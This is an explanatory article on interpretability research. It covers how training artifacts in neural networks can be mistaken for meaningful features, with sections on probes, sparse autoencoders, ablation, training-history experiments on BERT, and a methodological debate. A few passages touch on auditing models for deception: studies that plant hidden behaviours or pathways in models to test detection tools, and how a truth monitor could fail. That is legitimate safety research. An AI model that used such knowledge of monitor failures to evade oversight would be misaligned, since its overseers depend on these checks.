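# Training Artifacts Mistaken for Learned Features in Interpretability Research

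## Features, probes and the training process

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look inside trained networks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its internal numbers, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a statement. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. If some internal quantity reliably indicated deception, an auditor could monitor it even when a model's answers looked honest.

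A network's representations also depend partly on the order of the training data, how often each item appeared, the rule for updating the weights, and the random starting point. A training artifact is a property of these representations that changes with such details even when the task and the network's behaviour stay the same, and that researchers mistake for evidence of meaning or function.

### What researchers measure inside a network

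A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers, the activation, where $d$ typically runs to a few thousand. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

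$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, and the sum is everything the layers have added so far. Because layers only add to the stream, a contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the $d$-dimensional activation space. On this view, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, and the dot product $\phi_i^\top h$ estimates how strongly feature $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that works in some settings, and list counterexamples in which networks spread a concept over several interacting dimensions. The directions need not line up with individual neurons, which often respond to several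 unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to share neurons.

The word "feature" has competing definitions. Barez and colleagues use it only for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature as a property of the input, and its representation as whatever part of the activation can be predicted from that property, whether or not the model uses it. The looser definition is more convenient for studying artifacts, because the dispute is often about whether the model uses a represented property.

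A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ converts $Wh + b$ into a prediction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure on 113 datasets. They ran the model on every prompt, kept the activation at the last token, fitted a logistic regression to the labels, and scored it on held-out prompts. Their labels included whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room".

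A high score shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not whether later layers use it or whether the probe has found that property rather than a correlated one. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency, so a probe for one can succeed by detecting the other. They recommend comparing each probe with a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs. Measuring the gap between the two accuracies, called the probe's selectivity, guards against a classifier flexible enough to fit any labels.

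Probes need a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ with few active entries, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. The standard training objective is to minimise the average of

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. Researchers name a direction by examining the texts that activate it most, and they now often use another language model to do this. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check the result against.

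Probing and dictionary learning therefore supply candidates, which researchers can test by ablation: remove or zero part of the network's activity and see what changes in the output. For a single neuron this means setting its activation to zero. For a direction $w$ the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

A large drop in performance suggests that the network depended on the information along $w$. If performance does not drop, this is weaker evidence that the network did not depend on it, because the network may hold a copy of the same information elsewhere.

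### How training sets the weights

The activations depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which I treat as a single vector $\theta$.

 Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the developer's program takes a batch of examples, computes a loss (for a language model, a measure of how improbable the model made the actual next token), and works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

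$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

$B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This is plain gradient descent; large models use more elaborate rules built on it.

The final weights depend on the order of the training data because the program computes each gradient at the current weights. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there are two batches, the first with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the second with loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Training on the first batch and then the second leaves the weight at −0.25. Training on the same batches in the opposite order leaves it at +0.25. In both cases, the weight ends up closer to the value that minimizes the loss on the last batch.

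A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers often repeat an analysis over several seeds and average the results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that researchers who do this implicitly treat the details of each run as noise that the explanation doesn't have to cover.

Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. Most outsiders see only the last one, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints and the training data for the Allen Institute for AI's family of language models of the same name. Researchers can use these to find out when a structure appeared and whether it later faded.

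The learning rate usually changes during training. It climbs from near zero to a peak during warmup, and in most recipes it later decays. Some developers get part of the effect of decay by checkpoint averaging, which combines several checkpoints into one model by taking their mean, often weighted: $\bar\theta = \sum_i c_i \theta_i$, with the $c_i$ summing to 1. Anyone who probes such a model is studying parameters that no single training step produced. The procedure in *WSM* (2025) raises the rate linearly to its peak, holds it there, and repeatedly merges the latest $n$ checkpoints. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of training twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and then merged models from the runs.

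### A counterfactual test for artifacts

Suppose a study finds that a certain direction in a network separates true statements from false ones. Researchers can test whether this finding is a training artifact by changing one training factor, such as the order of the data, and retraining. If the new network performs the task equally well and behaves the same way, but the finding changes, then the finding depended on that factor and is not evidence of what the task requires.

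Retraining a model with one factor changed is a training-time intervention, and it takes care to hold the other factors constant. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained an earlier Olmo model with one billion weights, using the same architecture, the same initial weights, and the same batches except where the experiments altered them. The new run lasted only 100,000 steps, so its learning rate had to reach zero sooner than the original's. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters went back to the original model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and decayed its learning rate in the same way. Although the model is tiny by current standards, the retraining took 15 days on a machine with eight H100 processors.

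Forking a training run takes less compute than repeating it from the start. The researcher starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint and varies a single factor between them. This can reveal only the effects of factors that act after the split, not those of the initial weights or the earliest data.

Holding behaviour fixed is the hardest condition to meet. Lampinen and colleagues generally trained their networks until each feature reached more than 95% accuracy on unseen data, and often 100%. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, matched how often differently trained models showed a planted behaviour, and still found large differences in how easily interpretability tools exposed it. Both studies matched behaviour only on particular tests, and two networks can agree on a test while computing their answers differently. Biderman and colleagues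 cite cases where random variation between runs produced networks that fell into distinct clusters by how they generalised, each cluster with its own internal mechanism. When findings differ between such networks, each finding may accurately describe its own network.

If a direction disappears when a network is retrained, the result refutes the claim that networks doing this task represent truth in this way, but the original network may still rely on that direction.

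If a finding persists when models are retrained with one factor changed, this rules out only that factor as the explanation. For example, ten runs with different random seeds on the same corpus cannot reveal an effect of word frequency, because the frequencies are the same in every run.

### Three kinds of error

A leftover is a structure that had a function earlier in training and has none in the finished network. The clearest case comes from image classifiers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, in a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They scored each neuron by

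$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for the rest, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores close to 1.

Selectivity rose sharply during the first epochs (passes through the training data), then partly fell back in the early and middle layers. Ablating the selective neurons in those layers generally did more damage in the early epochs than later, and in the fully trained network it did less damage than ablating neurons at random. When Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity from the start of training, the network became significantly less accurate, but applying the same penalty from the fifth epoch onward made no substantial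 difference. They conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers are "vestigial remains of early training". In the last group of layers, the selective neurons stayed important throughout training. Calling a selective neuron a class detector is therefore a fair account of the finished network only in the last group of layers, and a researcher cannot tell from the neuron's responses alone whether that account applies.

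Ablation exposed the leftover in this case, but it will not always do so. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how a structure could lose its function after the rest of the network has become entangled with it. Removing the structure would then hurt performance, which would look like proof that it still had a function. Ablation may also make a structure seem unimportant because the trained network no longer needs it, even if the network needed it to learn its final solution, as seems to have been true of the early selective neurons.

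A different error is to mislabel a real signal. The probe reliably finds a direction, and the network may well use it, but the direction represents something other than its label, as with the part-of-speech probe that picks up word frequency. Ablation does little to catch this error, because removing a direction can show that it affects the network's behavior without showing what it represents.

The remaining error concerns the size of a feature's representation, which training can make larger or smaller than the feature's role would suggest, even when the feature is real, in use and correctly named. Lampinen and colleagues measured this size as the share of variance in the activations that the feature's value explains. They trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. The network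 learned both features perfectly, and each contributed to exactly one output, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clean clusters, separated by the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one.

The imbalance comes partly from the hard feature's complexity, which is a property of the task, and partly from the order of training, since the gap narrowed somewhat when the experimenters taught the hard feature first. Someone who saw only the plot might miss this and conclude that the network does one simple thing.

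### The tool has a training history too

Probes and SAEs are also fitted, using their own training data and settings, and SAEs start from a random initialisation. An apparent feature can result from this fitting alone and have nothing to do with how the model learned. Biderman and colleagues note that SAEs with different random initialisations can learn different features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls for a method's metrics to separate what a model learned from artifacts of its data or architecture.

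The counterfactual test can separate the effects of the tool's training from those of the model's training if the researcher retrains the tool first and the model second. Retraining only the tool, with the model frozen, shows how much the findings vary because of the tool. A new model usually needs a new probe or SAE, so a difference between two models reflects both sources. The researcher can attribute the difference to the model's training only where it exceeds the variation seen with the model frozen.

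### An invented example: truth and timing

Suppose a researcher wants a truth detector and has 1,000 statements that a model met during training, half of them true and half false. The numbers in this example are invented. The true statements mostly came late in training and the false ones mostly came early:

| | Learned early | Learned late |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 450 |
| False | 450 | 50 |

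Suppose the probe detects only whether the model learned a statement late, and labels late statements "true" and the rest "false". It labels 450 true statements and 450 false ones correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. When truth and timing are balanced, with 250 statements in each of the four combinations, the same probe labels 500 of 1,000 correctly, which is 50%, the same as guessing.

Both parts of the story are plausible. Developers do save special data for late in training. Ettinger and colleagues followed a broad first stage with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge. Activations can also encode when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used linear probes to distinguish entities learned early from those learned late, with about 90% accuracy.

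Scoring the cells separately would reveal the mistake. Let $p$ be the probe's accuracy on the 900 statements where timing agrees with truth, and $q$ its accuracy on the 100 where it does not. The headline score is $0.9p + 0.1q$, and the balanced score is $0.5p + 0.5q$. The timing probe has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it scores 90% on the first and 50% on the second. A truth probe with $p = q = 0.9$ scores 90% on both. The usual precautions would miss this difference. Testing on held-out statements does not help if they come from the same lopsided table. A control task with random labels would give about 50%, so the timing probe would still show a high selectivity of 40 points.

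Retraining a model with the order of the statements reversed can still leave a timing artifact undetected if the researcher also fits a new probe. Suppose a second model is trained on mostly true statements early and mostly false ones late, reversing the first model's proportions. The old rule, "late means true", would now score 10%. But a new probe fitted to the second model would score 90% again, because it would learn that late means false, and the result would look like a replication. Shuffling the statements before training prevents this mistake because timing then carries no information about truth, so a probe that relies on timing alone scores 50% however often the researcher refits it.

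## Three views on whether a model's history distorts what researchers find

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much an example like this should worry them. Most of them, as Barez and colleagues note, study a trained model as it stands, and ask what its activations represent or which components produce a behaviour. Many think this is enough, because experiments on the finished model can show what its parts do. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist at Boston University, has argued since 2023 that it isn't, and that researchers who ignore training will mistake leftovers and side effects for working parts. A third view is that traces of training are real information, which the model may well use, and that researchers go wrong by mislabelling it.

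Few people would deny that training is worth studying for its own sake. Barez and colleagues separate research that explains how mechanisms form and disappear from research that uses changes during training as a tool, for example to choose between two accounts of the finished model. Researchers disagree about whether claims about a finished model need the second kind of research.

### The case for studying only the finished model

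A model's weights and input determine everything it computes. Two models with exactly the same weights would therefore behave identically, even if their training histories differed. Training history can affect behaviour only through the weights, which researchers can examine directly.

A researcher can also intervene on them. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. Take "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet", which a model should continue with "is" and "are". If copying one direction from the plural run into the singular run makes the model switch to "are", then later layers can read grammatical number from that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. It learns an invertible matrix $W$ that re-expresses the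 activation in new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates between the runs, and converts back:

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left((I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that matches the swapped property. This is a more demanding test than ablation, where the only prediction is that the model will get worse. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even researchers who find features by correlation, such as with SAEs, often treat interventions as the final test of whether those features mean anything.

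The other support for this view is that similar features turn up in different models. If accidents of training had produced them, separately trained models should not share them. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, small research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. (The numbers give the approximate count of weights, in millions or billions.)

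They ran the same web text through both models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features matched the same one. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. Lan and colleagues compared how the two SAEs arranged these remaining features in space, using two measures that rotation doesn't affect. SVCCA reduces each set of feature directions to its main axes of variation and averages the best correlations between the two sets, with 1 meaning a perfect match. RSA measures how similarly the two models rank pairs of features by the distance between them.

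The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. An earlier Gemma model and its fine-tuned version scored 0.84. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but random pairing gave only 0.0004. Groups of related features also matched. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled, and 126 features for calendar terms scored 0.65, against 0.07. A few groups did not match, including the features for countries in one pair of Gemma layers.

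SAEs find plausible features even in transformers with random weights, so the resemblance could come from the text. To test this, Lan and colleagues randomized Pythia-70m, except for the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the randomized and original models with the same 100 million tokens. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, and both similarity scores were very low, even between matching layers. They conclude that the method detects something about the trained model's computation and not just the sparsity of text.

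That seems right, but the contrast is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. The SAEs in this check were worse than the ones used for the main Pythia results, which EleutherAI had trained on about 8 billion tokens. With these weaker SAEs, only 2 to 4% of pairs were kept even between trained models. Two sets trained on the same unmodified Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average score of just 0.376 between matching layers, so the fair comparison is between a score near zero and one near 0.4.

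A more basic limit is that the models in each pair shared a tokenizer and a developer. The Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order, so a feature produced by word frequency would probably recur in both. Recurrence is therefore strong evidence that a feature isn't an accident of a single training run, but it hardly helps rule out artifacts of the training setup the models share.

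It also holds better for some claims than others. Lan and colleagues say their results support only "weak" universality, in which models learn similar functions but implement them differently. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar finding by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanism stayed the same while its neurons changed. A claim about how models of a certain kind find the indirect object of a sentence may therefore carry over to a new model even if a claim about neuron 347 would not.

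### Saphra's case for history

*Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra's 2023 essay for The Gradient, is named for the habit of explaining a network from its final state alone. The title compares this habit to biology before Darwin, when people explained animals' traits with pleasing stories about their purpose. A trait can be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function. One trait may be needed before another can develop, as light sensing came before the complex eye, and traits can compete. Saphra thinks networks have analogues of all these because training is so uneven. Early in training, language models predict each word from the few words just before it, and they show more linguistic patterns only later. A structure that served the early strategy can remain at the end of training.

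The essay's best example concerns the claim that language models process sentences hierarchically. The usual evidence is that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar representations. But these words also tend to occur together. For example, "football" appears next to "match" far more often than next to "uncle". Co-occurrence alone might produce the similarity, and the finished model's representations don't show which explanation is right. The order of learning provides further evidence. Models learn local patterns first, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases, as one would expect if they processed sentences hierarchically.

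Saphra also describes nearly making this mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with many seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that training runs were getting stuck in separate regions, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Only the intermediate checkpoints could rule this out. They showed that models at the centre of either cluster became more tightly tied to it as training went on, though some models elsewhere moved to the better cluster.

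In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra used class-selective neurons as an example, saying that an image classifier performs better if prevented from developing them. The result comes from *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. Accuracy rose by over 2% for an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On another dataset, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, but removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%. Ranadive and colleagues' larger network got worse when they applied such a penalty from the start. Saphra's claim is therefore too general, but all these results indicate that high selectivity in a trained network is poor evidence that the network needs it.

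Saphra later used the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, to illustrate what better evidence would look like. Naturalists assumed from the eggs' appearance alone that their markings were camouflage. One naturalist proposed instead that the markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in its nest. That explanation prevailed because several independent kinds of evidence supported it. For instance, when nesting birds spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose the markings.

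The scheme sorts evidence in two ways: by whether it comes from a finished model or a training run, and by whether the researcher observes one case, correlates across many, or intervenes. Applied to a structure and the capability it supposedly supports, it looks like this:

| | Finished model | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | A capable model has the structure | The structure appears just before the capability |
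| Correlational | Across models, more structure goes with more capability | Across runs, an earlier structure goes with an earlier capability |
| Causal | Removing the structure harms the capability | Preventing the structure from forming prevents the capability |

In her 2023 essay, Saphra accepts that researchers can learn from a static model that a neuron responds to some property, or that a kind of information remains accessible. She thinks claims about what a structure is for, or whether the model needs it, also require evidence from the right-hand column.

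### Attention heads that track grammar

The fullest test of Saphra's argument concerns BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each word, a head assigns weights to the other words and takes more information from those with larger weights. Some heads give the largest weights to grammatical partners, such as a verb and its object.

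Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether BERT's attention heads track grammar, using newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated. They treated the other word to which a head gave the most weight as its prediction of a word's grammatical partner. One head in layer 8 was right for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places back. Another was right for 94.3% of determiners (words like "the"), compared with 51.7% for a fixed choice. No head did well across all relations. The best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that tracked particular relations but none that tracked grammar well overall, in both BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They warned that attention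 weights may not reveal much of what such models have learned about syntax.

These findings all come from observing finished models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, instead intervened on a translation model with 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. They attached a gate to each head, added a penalty for open gates, and trained the model further, which shut off the heads it needed least. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score by only 0.15 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. The heads with clear grammatical or positional roles were the last to be shut off.

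This result shows that a translation model keeps the function of those heads, though not necessarily in the same heads. It is sometimes read as showing that those particular heads are essential, which goes a little too far, because the model kept training while heads were removed, and some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar too. Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the reduced sets of heads. These did worse than the pruned models (28.4 against 28.9 BLEU for the smallest set), so heads that can be removed from the finished model may still have helped it to learn.

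In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) tested whether grammar-tracking attention matters to BERT. They began with the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT that another team had trained with different seeds. For each copy, they took the best head for every grammatical relation and calculated how often these heads picked out the correct related word. This accuracy did not correlate significantly with the model's loss or with its score on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". By itself, this result seems to count against the idea that the structure matters, although Saphra points out that random seeds may not vary the structure enough to make a difference.

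The training runs told a different story. Chen and colleagues trained BERT again with three seeds and recorded the same measures throughout. They placed each jump at the step where the curve $f$ bent upward most sharply, the $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

About 20,000 steps into training, the heads suddenly became good at finding grammatical partners, and the loss began to fall steeply. The heads' accuracy then levelled off, and the BLiMP score jumped. The same sequence appeared in every run. It also appeared when continuous measures replaced accuracy, so the suddenness was not an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. A separate check gave no sign that a change in the size of training steps was responsible.

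A structure can come before a capability without causing it, so they went on to control the structure during training. They added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two words, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. These are the averages over three seeds, with lower loss and higher BLiMP being better:

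| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure prevented the jump in grammar. Promoting the structure made the jump happen earlier, but it did not significantly improve the final score and made the model much worse at its main task. Brief suppression at the start gave a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure competes with another useful strategy, one that relies more on distant context, which the model picks up at around step 6,000 when they suppress the structure. When they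 continued the suppression well past that point, the structure never properly formed.

A threshold could explain all of this, though nobody has tested the idea directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only needs to reach a certain level for grammar to improve. If ordinary BERT models all reach that level, variation above it would make no difference, and the 25 MultiBERTs would show no correlation even though the structure matters.

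Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support a somewhat weaker claim. The suppressed models still scored between 0.62 and 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5, and Chen and colleagues also report that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what they lost. Because the penalty made models attend less to nearby words in general, and grammatical partners are often neighbours, part of the damage may have come from losing local context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related structure could be the cause. The jump in grammatical ability always followed the jump in structure, even when they shifted the latter, but this is consistent with either structure being the cause.

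They also started suppression at the beginning of training in every run and varied only how long it lasted. Their experiments therefore show that the structure matters for acquiring grammar, but not whether the finished model still relies on it. Ranadive and colleagues tested later reliance on selective neurons in image classifiers by applying the penalty late in training, and found that it no longer made much difference. The same experiment on BERT, with suppression starting after the jump in grammatical ability, would show whether these heads are also vestigial.

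The case supports Saphra's method more than her suspicions. Observation and pruning had suggested that grammar-tracking heads matter. The correlations cast doubt on that claim, but the training experiments mostly supported it.

### The argument over ablation

Saphra warns that removing a useless leftover from training can still hurt a network that has become entangled with it, so pruning and ablation may not settle what a part does.

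To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model answers "are" when the sum of several contributions is positive and "is" when it is negative. On some input the correct answer is "are", and the useful signal contributes +2. A leftover head contributes +5 of noise, and another component has learned to cancel the noise by contributing −5. The total is +2, and the model is right. If a researcher removes the head, the total becomes −3 and the model gets it wrong, so the head looks essential to grammar. Removing both the head and the component that cancels it returns the total to +2.

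Defenders of finished-model research can reasonably reply that the ablation in this example correctly showed that the model depends on the head, so an engineer would have learned that deleting it was unsafe. The mistake was to conclude that the head handles grammar, and better experiments on the same finished model would reveal that mistake. Researchers could remove parts in combination, or replace the head's output with its average over many inputs. Averaging leaves a constant contribution in place, though it would not help if the noise varied from input to input. A better test is to patch in the head's output from a plural sentence, because a head that carries only noise should not reliably turn "is" into "are".

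Still, the details of an intervention matter a lot. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, notes that results can depend on what the researcher puts in place of the removed activity, how they score the output, and which inputs they use for reference. It also cites work by Hase and colleagues, who used interventions to locate the layers where a language model stores a fact and found that these were not reliably the best layers to edit.

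The more serious objection to swaps is that they can put the network into states it never enters by itself. Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the point $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$. Both points are on the edge of the disc, but the combined point $(r, r)$ is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is well outside the disc. They found such departures in practice for DAS, for SAE reconstructions, and for patching along the average difference between two classes. Many are harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ sends the extra part $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the output doesn't change. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and the model may then produce the expected answer through that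 pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, have begun to measure how often this happens. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour didn't change. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions relied on them. DAS found the pathways readily. When they trained DAS on a model with the more visible kinds of pathway, on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of its successes worked mainly through those pathways.

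The results were much better in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and two Pythia models depended on neurons being outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure reached about 30% in one setting of a task that involved matching verbs to subjects. Liu and Chen made that setting deliberately hard by barring DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, so any success had to come from other directions. Their detector is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural, so these numbers could be too low. Still, for ordinary interventions on these models, the results so far favor the finished-model side.

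Defenders of this view can also argue that the complaint about entanglement applies to retraining. As the BERT experiments show, retraining a network with an extra penalty changes far more than one structure, and it produces a different network from the one the researcher set out to explain.

A model's training history does seem to help distinguish between accounts that fit the finished model equally well. If a structure produces a capability, the two should appear together. Biderman and colleagues give induction heads as their success story. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they form at the same time as models become better at learning from examples in the prompt. Later work found that models rely on these heads less as they memorize particular tasks in their weights. A researcher who looked at only one checkpoint might therefore dismiss the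 heads as unimportant if it was late in training, or overrate their role in the finished model if it was early.

### Traces of training as real information

Both sides in this dispute tend to treat a trace of training as an obstacle. But the model can also use that trace as a signal, in which case "artifact" is a poor word for it. This third view is easier to find in experimental results than in essays.

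Word frequency can fool a part-of-speech probe, but models may also use it. When Voita and colleagues traced how much each head contributed to their translation models' outputs, one head in the first layer stood out in every model, and it attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to one of the two least frequent tokens 83% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common ones. Whatever the reason for the head (rare words may simply carry most of the content), these models seem to track how common words were in training and use that information. A researcher who called this a "noun head" would be mislabeling a real mechanism.

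The same may be true of when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models kept a readable trace of when they had learned about an entity. Whether models use such traces is a question for the experiments on data order.

Unstable SAE features, which don't recur when an SAE is trained with a different seed, can still reflect reproducible structure in a model's activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal needed to reconstruct activations and make predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to uncommon surface forms, but together they reflect low-dimensional regions of activation space that do recur. Similarly, two people can describe the same tabletop with different axes, one using the edges and the other the diagonals.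 In a synthetic model where they knew the true features, Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that SAEs could recover the same region but represent it with different individual directions. The choice of directions comes from the tool, so a researcher who interprets each one as a separate concept is reading too much into it.

A model doesn't necessarily use a trace just because researchers can decode it. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the marker that separates segments of text. The pattern also appeared in a second version of BERT, which suggested a systematic cause rather than an accident of one run. But from layer 5 onward, changing the attention to the marker had almost no effect on BERT's output, so the most natural interpretation, that the marker collects information about the whole segment, was wrong. Clark and colleagues came to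 think that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether use should be the standard. Clark and colleagues say that finding a head that has learned a grammatical relation is important even if the model doesn't always use that head in its predictions. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to know what can be learned from text, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know what a signal will do when circumstances change. If a monitor is meant to detect truth but actually detects recency, it will fail when the two no longer coincide, even if the recency signal is genuine.

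### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Those who study finished models mainly want to know whether the model uses what they have found, and interventions are the natural way to test that. Saphra mainly wants to know why it is there, so she cares whether the finding changes when one training factor changes. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A feature could depend entirely on word frequencies in the training data and still drive the model's output. It would then not be a leftover from training, though its label may need to mention frequency. A feature could also persist through every change to the training recipe without affecting the output.

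All sides appeal to findings that recur across runs, but recurrence means little unless we know what the runs had in common. Voita and colleagues, for example, found the rare-word head in every translation model they examined, across three target languages and two collections of text, and its contribution to the output suggests that the models use it. But they did not retrain a model after making particular rare words common, so it is unclear whether the head follows frequency itself or something else about the words that happen to be rare.

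## The order in which data is learned
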